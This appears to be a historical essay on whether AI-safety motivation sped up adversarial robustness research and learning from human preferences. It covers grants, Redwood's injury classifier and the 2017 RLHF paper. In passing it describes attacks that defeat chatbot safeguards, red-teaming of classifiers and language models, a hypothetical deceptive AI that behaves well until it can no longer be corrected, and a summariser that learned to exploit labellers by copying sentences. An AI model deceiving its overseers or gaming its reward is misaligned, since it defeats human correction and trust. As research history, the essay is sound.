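AI safety concerns do not seem to have motivated this critique. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study real threats and build on older work on spam and malware, and their argument does not mention catastrophe from advanced AI. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with some of it and defended research on tiny changes as basic science. He had spent a year at OpenAI, and the acknowledgements thank Catherine Olsson, who later made robustness grants for Open Philanthropy. These connections to AI safety are slight, and the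 security argument does not depend on them.

However, people with a safety motive took up the idea within two months. In September 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Olsson, Christiano, Goodfellow, Carlini and two colleagues, announced a contest with no limit on how much an attacker could change. Defenders had to publish their code, attackers could study it without a time limit, and the organisers would award the final defence prize only after checking that every attack had failed. Google Brain had already run a large contest at the NIPS conference in 2017, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) with participants from Tsinghua, Johns Hopkins, Yale, Baidu, Microsoft and Sony.

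The field usually scores a model by an average, the share of test images on which an attack succeeds. The contest asked for a model that makes no confident mistakes. Someone who fears that a powerful system could cause a disaster by failing once has good reason to prefer that standard, and no reason to care whether the input that triggers the failure looks normal.

### The grants of 2021 and 2022

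Open Philanthropy made most of its grants specifically for robustness around 2021. It placed them in its programme on potential risks from advanced AI and gave almost the same reason each time, which was to support research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, a record from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a second purpose for Robin Jia's grant. This was generalisation to unfamiliar data, the problem that Amodei and colleagues had called distributional shift. Longterm Wiki has copies of several of the funder's records, including *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*.

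| Recipient | Date | Amount | Robustness work before the grant | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Wagner, UC Berkeley | about 2021 | $330,000 | Broke published defences with Carlini, 2017 and 2018 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | about 2021 | $330,000 | Defences with mathematical guarantees, 2018 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | about 2021 | $330,792 | Co-author of the Madry group's 2017 paper | Open Philanthropy |
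| Shibani Santurkar, Stanford | August 2021 | $330,792 | Co-author of 2018 papers on robust training with Madry's group | Longterm Wiki |
| Robin Jia, Southern California | August 2021 | $320,000 | Co-author of a 2017 paper on adversarial examples for reading comprehension | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan, UC Berkeley | August 2021 | $87,829 | Defences with mathematical guarantees, January 2018 | Open Philanthropy |
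| Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | July 2022 | $343,235 | As above | Open Philanthropy, Longterm Wiki |
| Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | after January 2021 | $114,000 | Took part in the 2017 contest; defence paper, 2018 | Open Philanthropy |

"About 2021" is an estimate based on the wording, size and investigator that these grants share with the dated ones. The eight amounts in the table add up to $2.19 million. The full total is higher, because Xie had also received a grant in January 2021 and Open Philanthropy named the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Tübingen as further recipients in a newsletter.

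All seven researchers had published on robustness by 2018, well before they received the grants, and several were already well known for this work when Open Philanthropy funded them. The grants may have let them do more of it. The $114,000 to Xie, for example, covered salaries and other costs for two graduate students. Early-career funding can also matter more than its size suggests, because a new professor with funded students can set a research direction for years. But the grants' stated purposes did not include a different kind of robustness work from what the researchers were already doing.

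Jacob Steinhardt's research is a better candidate for an effect of safety motivation. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and had written about AI safety before that. In January 2018 he, Raghunathan and Percy Liang published one of the early defences with a mathematical guarantee, a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the network's answer. In December 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $1,111,000 for his group's work on robustness and several other subjects, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Steinhardt's concern about safety came before this research, but Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon was working on the same kind of guarantee at about the same time, so Steinhardt's group probably brought the idea forward by months at most.

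### DARPA's alternative

In February 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) justified the programme with the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, the kind of attack that Gilmer's group had called impractical seven months earlier. But DARPA shared the group's main complaint that existing defences protected only against attacks their designers had defined in advance, and it wanted defences that would work more widely.

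DARPA described robustness as a "rapidly proliferating field" in *GARD* and planned several awards. One, worth $3.1 million, went to researchers at the University of Maryland. According to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, they were concerned about systems that detect terrorist material, copyright violations and fake news. Another funded a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort led by Intel with the Georgia Institute of Technology. In December 2021, DARPA released a testbed, datasets and tools so that other researchers could evaluate their own defences (DARPA, 2021).

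DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing in 2025, because the work was ending. The 2024 request is more than four times the total in the table above, and the Maryland award alone is about 40% larger than that total. The comparison is rough, since the table omits some grants and a budget request isn't the same as spending. But it shows that a funder with no interest in catastrophic AI risk was putting millions of dollars into the same subject two years before most of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants. DARPA's motive was independent of AI safety, so its funding counts as a substitute for safety-motivated grants.

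Without Open Philanthropy's money, Kolter and Wagner would very likely have continued their robustness research, with fewer students or with money from someone else. The money could have made a larger difference to researchers starting their first laboratories.

### One failure, almost never

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, produced the clearest example of robustness research shaped by safety concerns from the beginning. Christiano proposed the project. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that avoids even a single catastrophic failure after its release. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. Given three sentences of a story, the system had to write a fourth in which nobody gets physically hurt.

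A language model trained on fan fiction proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier estimated the probability that it contained an injury. The system rejected any sentence that scored above a threshold and tried again. The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 story snippets that contractors had labelled, about 10% of them injurious. They then attacked it in three rounds. People wrote injuries that the classifier missed, then a language model paraphrased the successful examples, and finally people used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team retrained the classifier on the new examples it had missed.

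The researchers set the threshold at about 0.2%, so the system rejected any sentence with even a slight chance of describing an injury. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. Readers who compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones still preferred the filtered version a little over 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
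|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Attackers needed about twice as long to find a failure, but they still found one in under an hour. The failures that contractors found in the final classifier were mostly milder or only implied, but team members found worse ones in their own attacks. The training made no measurable difference on ordinary text, where the low failure rate appears to come mostly from the low threshold.

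The table's first row also shows why such a goal is hard to test. If a classifier misses none of n injuries, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n by the usual statistical rule, or about 0.12% for 2,447 injuries. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would have needed 3 million injurious snippets. Only 2.4% of the test snippets were injurious, so people would have had to read more than 120 million snippets to find that many. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long a determined attacker takes to find a failure.

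Their method was not new. Researchers at Facebook had used a similar cycle of attack and retraining on an offensive-language classifier in 2019, and Facebook and its collaborators had built test sets in the same way. Redwood's Nate Thomas later agreed that these were the right comparison, though he thought the one Facebook model he had tried was much less robust. His agreement is stronger evidence than his judgment about robustness, because the comparison made his own laboratory's work look less original.

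Most researchers who train models on attacks hope to lower the error rate, and they choose tasks hard enough that people can easily find mistakes. Redwood instead chose an easy task and tried to nearly eliminate one kind of mistake, hoping the techniques would later help control powerful AI. A company filtering offensive comments can tolerate a few failures in a thousand, so it had little reason to run this experiment.

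### From pictures to chatbots

From 2023, the field's main focus shifted from image classifiers to language models. Researchers now typically worry, rather than about mislabelled pictures, that someone will talk a chatbot into helping with something its developer has forbidden, such as making a weapon, or that a hidden instruction in a document will misdirect an AI system acting for a user.

The rules of the older research do not fit this problem, because a person typing to a chatbot can write anything and has no reason to make only tiny changes to a given text. Gilmer's group had recommended studying a similar, freer kind of attacker, but the field began doing so because language models became popular products. In October 2025, Biggio contrasted two decades of work on "toy problems" that had a clear mathematical formulation with newer attacks that are more realistic but harder to evaluate.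 It is harder to tell whether a defence has worked for a chatbot than for an image classifier, because there is no agreed definition of what a chatbot should refuse, whereas a picture of a school bus has a correct label.

Biggio's main example of the change is a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, including Kolter and Carlini, who reported that deliberately constructed text could defeat the safeguards of several well-known chatbots. Kolter was an Open Philanthropy grantee, and a three-year grant from about 2021 would still have been running, so this may be the most valuable research that money supported. But he had worked on adversarial examples since at least 2018, and would have had good reason to study chatbots anyway once hundreds of millions of people were using them.

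Facebook's 2019 experiment had already dealt with offensive language in conversation, and in 2022 a team at DeepMind, then Google's sister laboratory, used one language model to search for harmful answers from another. One of the DeepMind researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had previously worked with Christiano on human feedback at OpenAI. The leaders were therefore AI companies protecting their products, university security researchers, and people in both companies and universities who were motivated by safety. By 2026, the Waseda group's continuation of Carlini's list included attacks on chatbots as well as image classifiers. Users trying to get around chatbots' rules would have forced companies to work on the problem even if nobody had feared a catastrophe.

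### Effects on timing and direction

Safety money had very little effect on when the field grew, because the field was already large when most of the grants arrived. Even if each of the seven researchers in the grants table wrote five robustness papers a year and would have written none without the money, which is surely too generous, that would be 35 papers a year, less than 2% of the roughly 2,000 that appeared annually. Better papers count for more, but these researchers were already writing good ones before the grants. Safety-motivated researchers may have sped up robustness research on language models by some months, because they developed testing methods before the public had chatbots to attack. A gain of years is implausible, because companies and security researchers had strong reasons to start as soon as the products came out.

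Safety concern had a larger, though still modest, effect on the direction of robustness research. Christiano had a part in the 2016 list, the 2018 contest and the 2022 experiment, and the last two both aimed to rule out a serious failure altogether, which was rare elsewhere. Security researchers and DARPA independently criticized the focus on tiny changes, so safety concern deserves little credit for that criticism. The interest in making one failure almost impossible has no equally good explanation outside AI safety, although the project that pursued this goal most directly did not achieve it.

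The move to chatbots also makes the causes harder to separate, because it connects robustness to learning from human preferences. Chatbots learned many of the refusals that attackers now try to overcome through training on people's judgements. If safety researchers changed when or how that training arrived, they also influenced what robustness researchers study today, even though safety grants for robustness had little to do with that influence.

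## Learning from human preferences: the 2017 experiments and their precursors

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated the method behind many of these refusals. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which clip was better, and trained the agent on the answers. They presented the work partly as a step towards solving the safety problem of AI systems whose objectives do not match human values, and cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They also cited ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from ratings or rankings, and wrote that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as two papers by a French group.

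### Robots that people could judge but not program

Researchers were teaching agents with human feedback by 2009, when W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER. In TAMER, a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict those signals. In 2011 Pilarski and colleagues used a trainer's feedback to teach a controller for a powered artificial limb. Both experiments used real people as trainers, but the tasks were small. Christiano and colleagues point out that an agent could learn TAMER's tasks relatively quickly, and that Pilarski's agent learned only while the trainer was giving feedback. To teach an agent an Atari game that way, a person would have to watch thousands of hours of play.

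Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, at the University of Paris-Sud, came to the problem from swarm robotics. An engineer may know what a swarm should do together but not what reward to give each robot, and can hardly demonstrate the behaviour. The engineer can still watch two attempts and say which was better. In 2011 the group published a method that learns from such judgements, and in *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) reduced the number of judgements needed.

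The robot makes an attempt, and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The robot sorts its own sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes the attempt by the share of time it spent in each. The attempt's score is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by its cluster's weight. Suppose moving freely has a weight of +1 and pushing against a wall has a weight of −1, and there are no other clusters. If the robot moves freely 70% of the time, the attempt scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it moves freely 40% of the time, the attempt scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the expert prefers the second attempt, the algorithm has to change the weights. The robot then searches for a new behaviour that could beat the best one under weights that fit all the expert's answers so far. The score is already a simple reward model, because the robot fits it to comparisons and then tries to increase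 it.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on two standard problems: rocking a car with a weak engine back and forth to get it up a hill, and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over twelve months, balancing tumour size against toxicity. A computer program played the expert. In the cancer problem, for example, it preferred whichever treatment left the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity. After about 15 comparisons, the method matched inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two rounds on the cancer problem and seven on the car, but it started from a good demonstration. The networks controlling the car and the doses had 37 and 397 adjustable numbers. A European Union project and a Franco-Japanese one partly funded the research.

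A second group presented a similar idea at the same European conference in 2011. Johannes Fürnkranz and three colleagues had their agent try each action available in a situation, play on to the end, and rank the actions by the results. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012) then set out a formal framework, with a first simple version of the method and two case studies. The preferences came from the measured results of each attempt, so no person judged them. The French group knew of this work and used the same simulated cancer patient. The two groups had different reasons for avoiding numerical rewards, and neither mentioned dangerous AI.

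*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli at Oregon State University, mattered more for later work because it asked the expert to compare short snippets of behaviour instead of whole attempts. Both snippets began from the same situation, and most lasted ten time steps. The expert was again a program, which was given a good way to do the task and usually chose the snippet closer to it. The agents learned to swing a two-link robot into a handstand, drive the car up its hill, balance a pole on a cart and keep a bicycle upright. Their policies, the rules for choosing actions, had between 12 and 100 parameters.

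On the hill-climbing car task, Wilson and colleagues did as well with 50 comparisons selected to change the agent's beliefs as much as possible as with 500 chosen at random. On the handstand, where 25 random comparisons were enough, careful selection made little difference. The US Office of Naval Research funded this work.

In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz opened a preliminary survey, also titled *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by remarking on the approach's popularity. They thought it was still unclear, though, what counted as preference learning. The full version, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* by Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), has a table of fifteen approaches. One is the method of Christiano's group, and the other fourteen date from 2010 to 2016. Ten of the fourteen estimate a numerical function for what the expert wants, as a reward model does.

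The older research was small in scale. According to Wirth and colleagues, methods that searched directly for a good policy typically handled fewer than a hundred parameters. Other methods needed an accurate model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, which engineers often lack. Wirth and colleagues also give a reason to avoid numerical rewards. If a patient's death should count as infinitely bad, for example, the usual algorithms break down, and a researcher has to pick an arbitrary finite number instead.

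### How the 2017 method works

Christiano and colleagues ran four steps in a continuous cycle, with a neural network for the policy and others for the predicted reward.

1. The agent acts in its environment, and the system cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from its behaviour.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or says that they cannot be compared. The system discards pairs of the last kind.
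3. The reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward, and the improved agent supplies new clips.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and adding these up gives the clip's total, R. The totals determine the probability that a person will prefer the first clip:

P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

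Suppose the predicted totals are 2 and 1. Since e² is 7.39 and e¹ is 2.72, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Christiano's group credited the formula to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

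The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. It is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick the second. Training raises the total of the chosen clip and lowers the other, with a stronger adjustment when the model gave the choice a lower probability. The gradient with respect to each total has magnitude 0.27 if the person picks the first clip and 0.73 if they pick the second. When the person calls the clips equal, the loss is the average of the two losses, and it is smallest when both clips have the same total.

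People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. In the example, this lowers the probability only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71. The assumption matters more when the clips' totals are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong button, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, and that single mistake could distort the model. With the correction, the loss is only about 3.

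The reward model has to infer which moments made a clip better from many comparisons of whole clips. Similarly, a football fan could work out who the good players were from only the results of many matches between mixed teams. Each comparison carries little information, so the researchers tried to choose useful ones. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They acknowledged that this method was crude, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

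The cycle has to keep running because the agent's behavior changes as it learns. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and trained the agent on a fixed reward model. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model, trained on early clips, had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent learned to do that part.

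### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The researchers first chose tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. In eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged body walk, people answered 700 questions per task. One of the researchers answered for two of the tasks because time was short, and contractors answered for the rest after reading one or two sentences of instructions. Agents trained on these answers nearly matched ones that learned from the real score. On most tasks, human answers were only slightly less useful than those of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score.

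On the walking task, people's answers worked better than the program's. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their answers guided the agent better than the score's bonus for staying up. With 1,400 answers from the program, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true score. Christiano's group suspected that the model gave some reward to whatever usually comes just before success, so the agent got useful feedback earlier.

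The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, an agent seldom overtakes another car by chance, so it learns little from the score. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained on the score. In Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two from that game are hard to judge. On most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on the program's answers, or slightly worse. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

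The third set of experiments had no score to compare the results with. The researchers used 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips and land upright, a behavior they would have struggled to write a reward for. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic.

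| Experiment | Task | Judge | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Hill-climbing car; simulated cancer patient | Program | about 15 each |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Hill-climbing car | Program | 50 selected or more than 500 random |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Eight robot tasks | Mostly contractors | 700 each |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 each |
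| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Backflip | The researchers | 900 |

### The difference from the older methods

The main advance was in scale, and Christiano and colleagues claimed no more than that. Akrour's group had worked with systems that could move in about four ways and had described them with features chosen in advance. The 2017 agents included robots with dozens of moving parts and Atari players with no hand-made features. A deep network computed the learned reward, so it could be a complicated function.

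Short clips made the larger scale practical. Akrour's group had asked people to judge whole attempts, which made each answer slow. Christiano's group collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. Clips also had an advantage over single images. People took a while to understand a situation however little of it they saw, so a longer clip made better use of that time.

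The idea of judging fragments of behavior was published before 2017. Akrour and colleagues suggested in 2012 that experts might like or dislike only part of an attempt, and proposed learning from preferences over parts. Wilson's group had already done this, but its method required a simulator that could start both snippets from the same situation, and it assumed that the expert was comparing each snippet with one ideal way of behaving. The 2017 method needed neither such a simulator nor that assumption, and it worked with real people who knew nothing about the algorithm.

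The older researchers also seem to have had a different kind of expert in mind. They treated the expert's attention as scarce and worked hard to get by with a few dozen answers, whereas Christiano's group hired people to answer thousands of easy questions. This was sensible because deep reinforcement learning already used a lot of computing. The group estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage, so halving the number of questions again would have saved only $18 a run.

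None of the main components was new. The clips resembled Wilson's, the reward model resembled Akrour's, the formula was from 1952, and other researchers had developed the reinforcement learning algorithms. Combining them still took skill and a willingness to try something that might well have failed.

### Christiano's reasons, and his manager's advice

Christiano's motive is well documented. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, he said he started from a utilitarian concern for very large future populations and asked what could affect them permanently. His answers included human extinction and handing over decisions to AI systems whose goals differ from people's. He later told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

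Christiano expected the simple version of learning from human judgements to run into trouble eventually, because people cannot always tell whether an action had good consequences, and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he explains that his more ambitious ideas, such as having people use AI assistants to judge more capable AI, all involved learning from expensive feedback. He thought few researchers would take an interest in the later problems unless somebody showed that such learning was practical.

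Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and considered a version with synthetic feedback, with a program supplying a realistic number of answers. Amodei, who was then his manager and had co-written the 2016 list of safety problems, persuaded him that using people straight away would be more convincing. The published experiments are consistent with this account, since most of the curves in the paper come from a program's answers, with results from people's answers shown beside them for comparison.

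Amodei's advice probably explains much of the paper's effect on other researchers. Wilson's group had already shown that an agent could learn from a program's comparisons. If Christiano's paper had used only synthetic answers, it would have been a larger and deeper version of that result, but it would have left open whether ordinary people could judge clips consistently enough to train an agent. Christiano calls the project's success surprising, which suggests that he had some doubts.

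The earlier papers partly support his recollection that others thought human feedback too expensive. Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning spent years on the approach, so they did not think it hopeless, but they assumed it had to work with very few human answers. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues criticised several methods for ignoring the fact that an expert's judgement can cost more than another attempt by the agent. Deep-learning researchers who had seen agents need thousands of hours of practice had even more reason to assume that people could not give enough feedback.

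Leike, another co-author, was also already interested in the problem. In 2016 he had written a workshop paper with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier about agents that must give something up to see their rewards, much like a system that must ask a person for feedback. Christiano and his co-authors thank OpenAI and DeepMind in the 2017 paper for encouraging the collaboration, so the project had support at two of the best-equipped laboratories in the field.

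### Who else could have written the paper

The strongest candidate was the group at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. In *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) had already estimated a reward function from comparisons and used it in a reinforcement learning algorithm that needed no model of the environment. They reported learning policies for continuous movement from a small number of preferences. Akrour had also moved to Darmstadt by the time of the 2017 survey, which brought together researchers from two of the early groups. Wirth (2017) defended his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, on 21 June 2017, the same month Christiano's group released their paper.

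The Darmstadt researchers' work on preferences also did not depend on AI safety. Their survey cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the example of a robot that hides dirt instead of cleaning it up, but they submitted the survey only six months after that paper appeared and had already been publishing on preferences for years. They added Christiano's method when they revised the survey in 2017, and gave it one row in a long table.

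Several other teams had some of the experience needed for the 2017 work. Layla El Asri, Bilal Piot, Olivier Pietquin and two colleagues published a method in 2016 for learning rewards from scored behaviour. Piot and Pietquin, who could have written something like the 2017 paper, later read drafts of it. A team that included Michael Littman was teaching agents with live human feedback in early 2017. In robotics and imitation learning, Chelsea Finn and colleagues, and separately Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, had used deep networks in 2016 to scale up other ways of learning what a person wants. Christiano and colleagues described their work as part of this trend.

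A group at the University of California, Berkeley, was also close to Christiano's method. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others had described a game in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows, and Christiano's method is a special case of that game. Russell was publicly warning about the risks of very capable AI, so a Berkeley paper would probably have had much the same motive. It would show that others could have done the work without Christiano, but not that they would have done it without a concern for safety.

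A rough calculation suggests how long the wait might have been. Suppose that four teams with no safety motive could have written the paper, each with a 10% chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that at least one would succeed within a year is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%, and it would pass 50% after about 20 months. If each team had a 20% chance, those figures would be 59% and nine months. For the typical wait to be five years, each team's chance would have to be only about 3% a year, which seems too low for researchers who had been working on neighbouring problems.

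These chances are guesses, and the teams were not quite independent, since they read the same papers. But the dates also suggest that the wait would have been short. Networks had learned Atari games directly from the screen since 2013, but the algorithms that Christiano's group used for robots and games date from 2015 and 2016, as does the OpenAI software that gave researchers a common set of test environments. The paper therefore came one or two years after the tools were available. Christiano began working full time at OpenAI in 2017 and the paper came out that June, so the project took at most a few months once he could work on it full time. Each run was cheap enough that a university group could have afforded the work.

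But nobody outside the safety community had combined preference learning with deep reinforcement learning. The first deep Atari player appeared four years before the 2017 paper, yet as late as 2016 preference researchers were still working with methods that learned from a handful of answers. If cheap computing had been enough, somebody could have tried the same thing in 2015 with most of the same parts. Researchers often keep the habits of their own field, and the work needed someone interested in both the older preference papers and the new deep-learning algorithms.

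Safety motivation therefore most likely made this paper appear one or two years earlier than it otherwise would have. Christiano said of RLHF in general that it became "increasingly overdetermined" that people would do it, which fits a moderate effect that shrinks as more people enter the field.

European, French and American naval funds supported the early papers in this line of research. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which cites both Akrour's 2011 paper and Christiano's, acknowledges partial support from Open Philanthropy. That support came too late to have started the field, though it could have helped extend it.

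If researchers in Darmstadt had written an equivalent paper, it would probably have led to better robots. They described preferences as a remedy for badly designed rewards, and in the survey they discussed how to get more out of each answer. Christiano wanted to know whether people could supervise future systems more capable than themselves. This led him to questions whose answers are hard to judge and, within months, to a first attempt with text. Others, including Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues in 2012, had already used preferences for dialogue. But the safety researchers had a reason to regard language as the main test of the method rather than one application among many, and few people outside their circle had that reason in 2017.

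## Human feedback for language models, 2017 to 2022

In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped Christiano build a first prototype for text. It used a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time. Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but OpenAI did not publish one until September 2019.

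During those years, researchers in machine translation, dialogue and summarisation were also training systems on people's judgements, and some had started before Christiano's 2017 paper. They wanted better or cheaper language software, so their work is the best available evidence of how human feedback for language models would have developed without OpenAI's safety staff.

### Learning to translate from ratings

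Translation systems normally learn from professional translations, which are expensive. Someone who knows both languages can judge a translation much faster than they can write one. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, designed a system that learns from such judgements. For each sentence, it produces one translation and receives a score for it, but not the correct translation or the scores other translations would have received. "Bandit" refers to the one-armed bandit, a slot machine whose player sees only the payout of the lever just pulled.

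In the experiment, a program gave the feedback instead of users. It compared each translation with a professional one using BLEU, a standard measure of overlap in wording, and gave the system only the score. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler then extended the method to neural networks in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017). *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) describes a competition on the problem that a translation conference ran that year.

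In July 2017, a month after Christiano's group released their paper, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback" in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. To avoid the cost of a user study, they also simulated the raters, but gave them realistic faults: coarse grades, inconsistent scores and, for non-experts, a bias towards harshness or leniency. The task is hard because the system gets a score for only one of about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word sentences from a 50,000-word vocabulary. Their recurrent network still improved with realistic levels of noise.

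In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had sixteen university students rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and fourteen compare the translations in pairs. They trained a reward model on the ratings and then trained the translation system against it, which raised the system's BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1. Training on professional translations of similar material raised the score by about 7 points, so anyone who could get such translations had little reason to use ratings.

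In an earlier trial, users of an online shop had given 148,000 star ratings to translated product titles, but a system trained on them did not improve, and Kreutzer's group blamed unreliable ratings. The 2018 paper used a method from Christiano's group for learning from pairs, so by then the translation work was no longer completely independent of the safety work.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained dialogue systems on signals that people give without being asked for a rating. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of a system trained to maximise ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries similar to BLEU. The German Research Foundation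 partly funded this project, as it had Kreutzer's.

### OpenAI's smart copiers

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. He wanted to start with human feedback and move on to debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges who is right. Debate needs systems that can use language, and Irving was more convinced than Christiano that they should work on language models. In 2018 he started a larger team. It had to build much of its own software for training large models while other OpenAI staff were developing GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word of web pages.

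The team's first paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), appeared in the same month as Böhm's. Daniel Ziegler, the first author, later led Redwood's experiment on injuries in fiction. The team started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied people who read four possible continuations of a text and picked the best. When the goal was a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 such choices were enough for people to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

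Training models to summarise was harder. After training on 60,000 of the labellers' choices, the model wrote summaries that they preferred to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. But it had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It also lost to a simple program that copies the first three sentences of any text. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalise copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues described their models as "smart copiers" and blamed the quality of the data.

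They gave two reasons for the research: ordinary training cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes on its own, and proposals such as debate need people and machines to communicate in language. A product team could have given the first reason, but the second came from Irving and Christiano's plans for supervising much stronger systems.

### The penalty for drifting

A language model trained only to please a reward model soon finds text that scores well and makes no sense. The OpenAI papers therefore train it on the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

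R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

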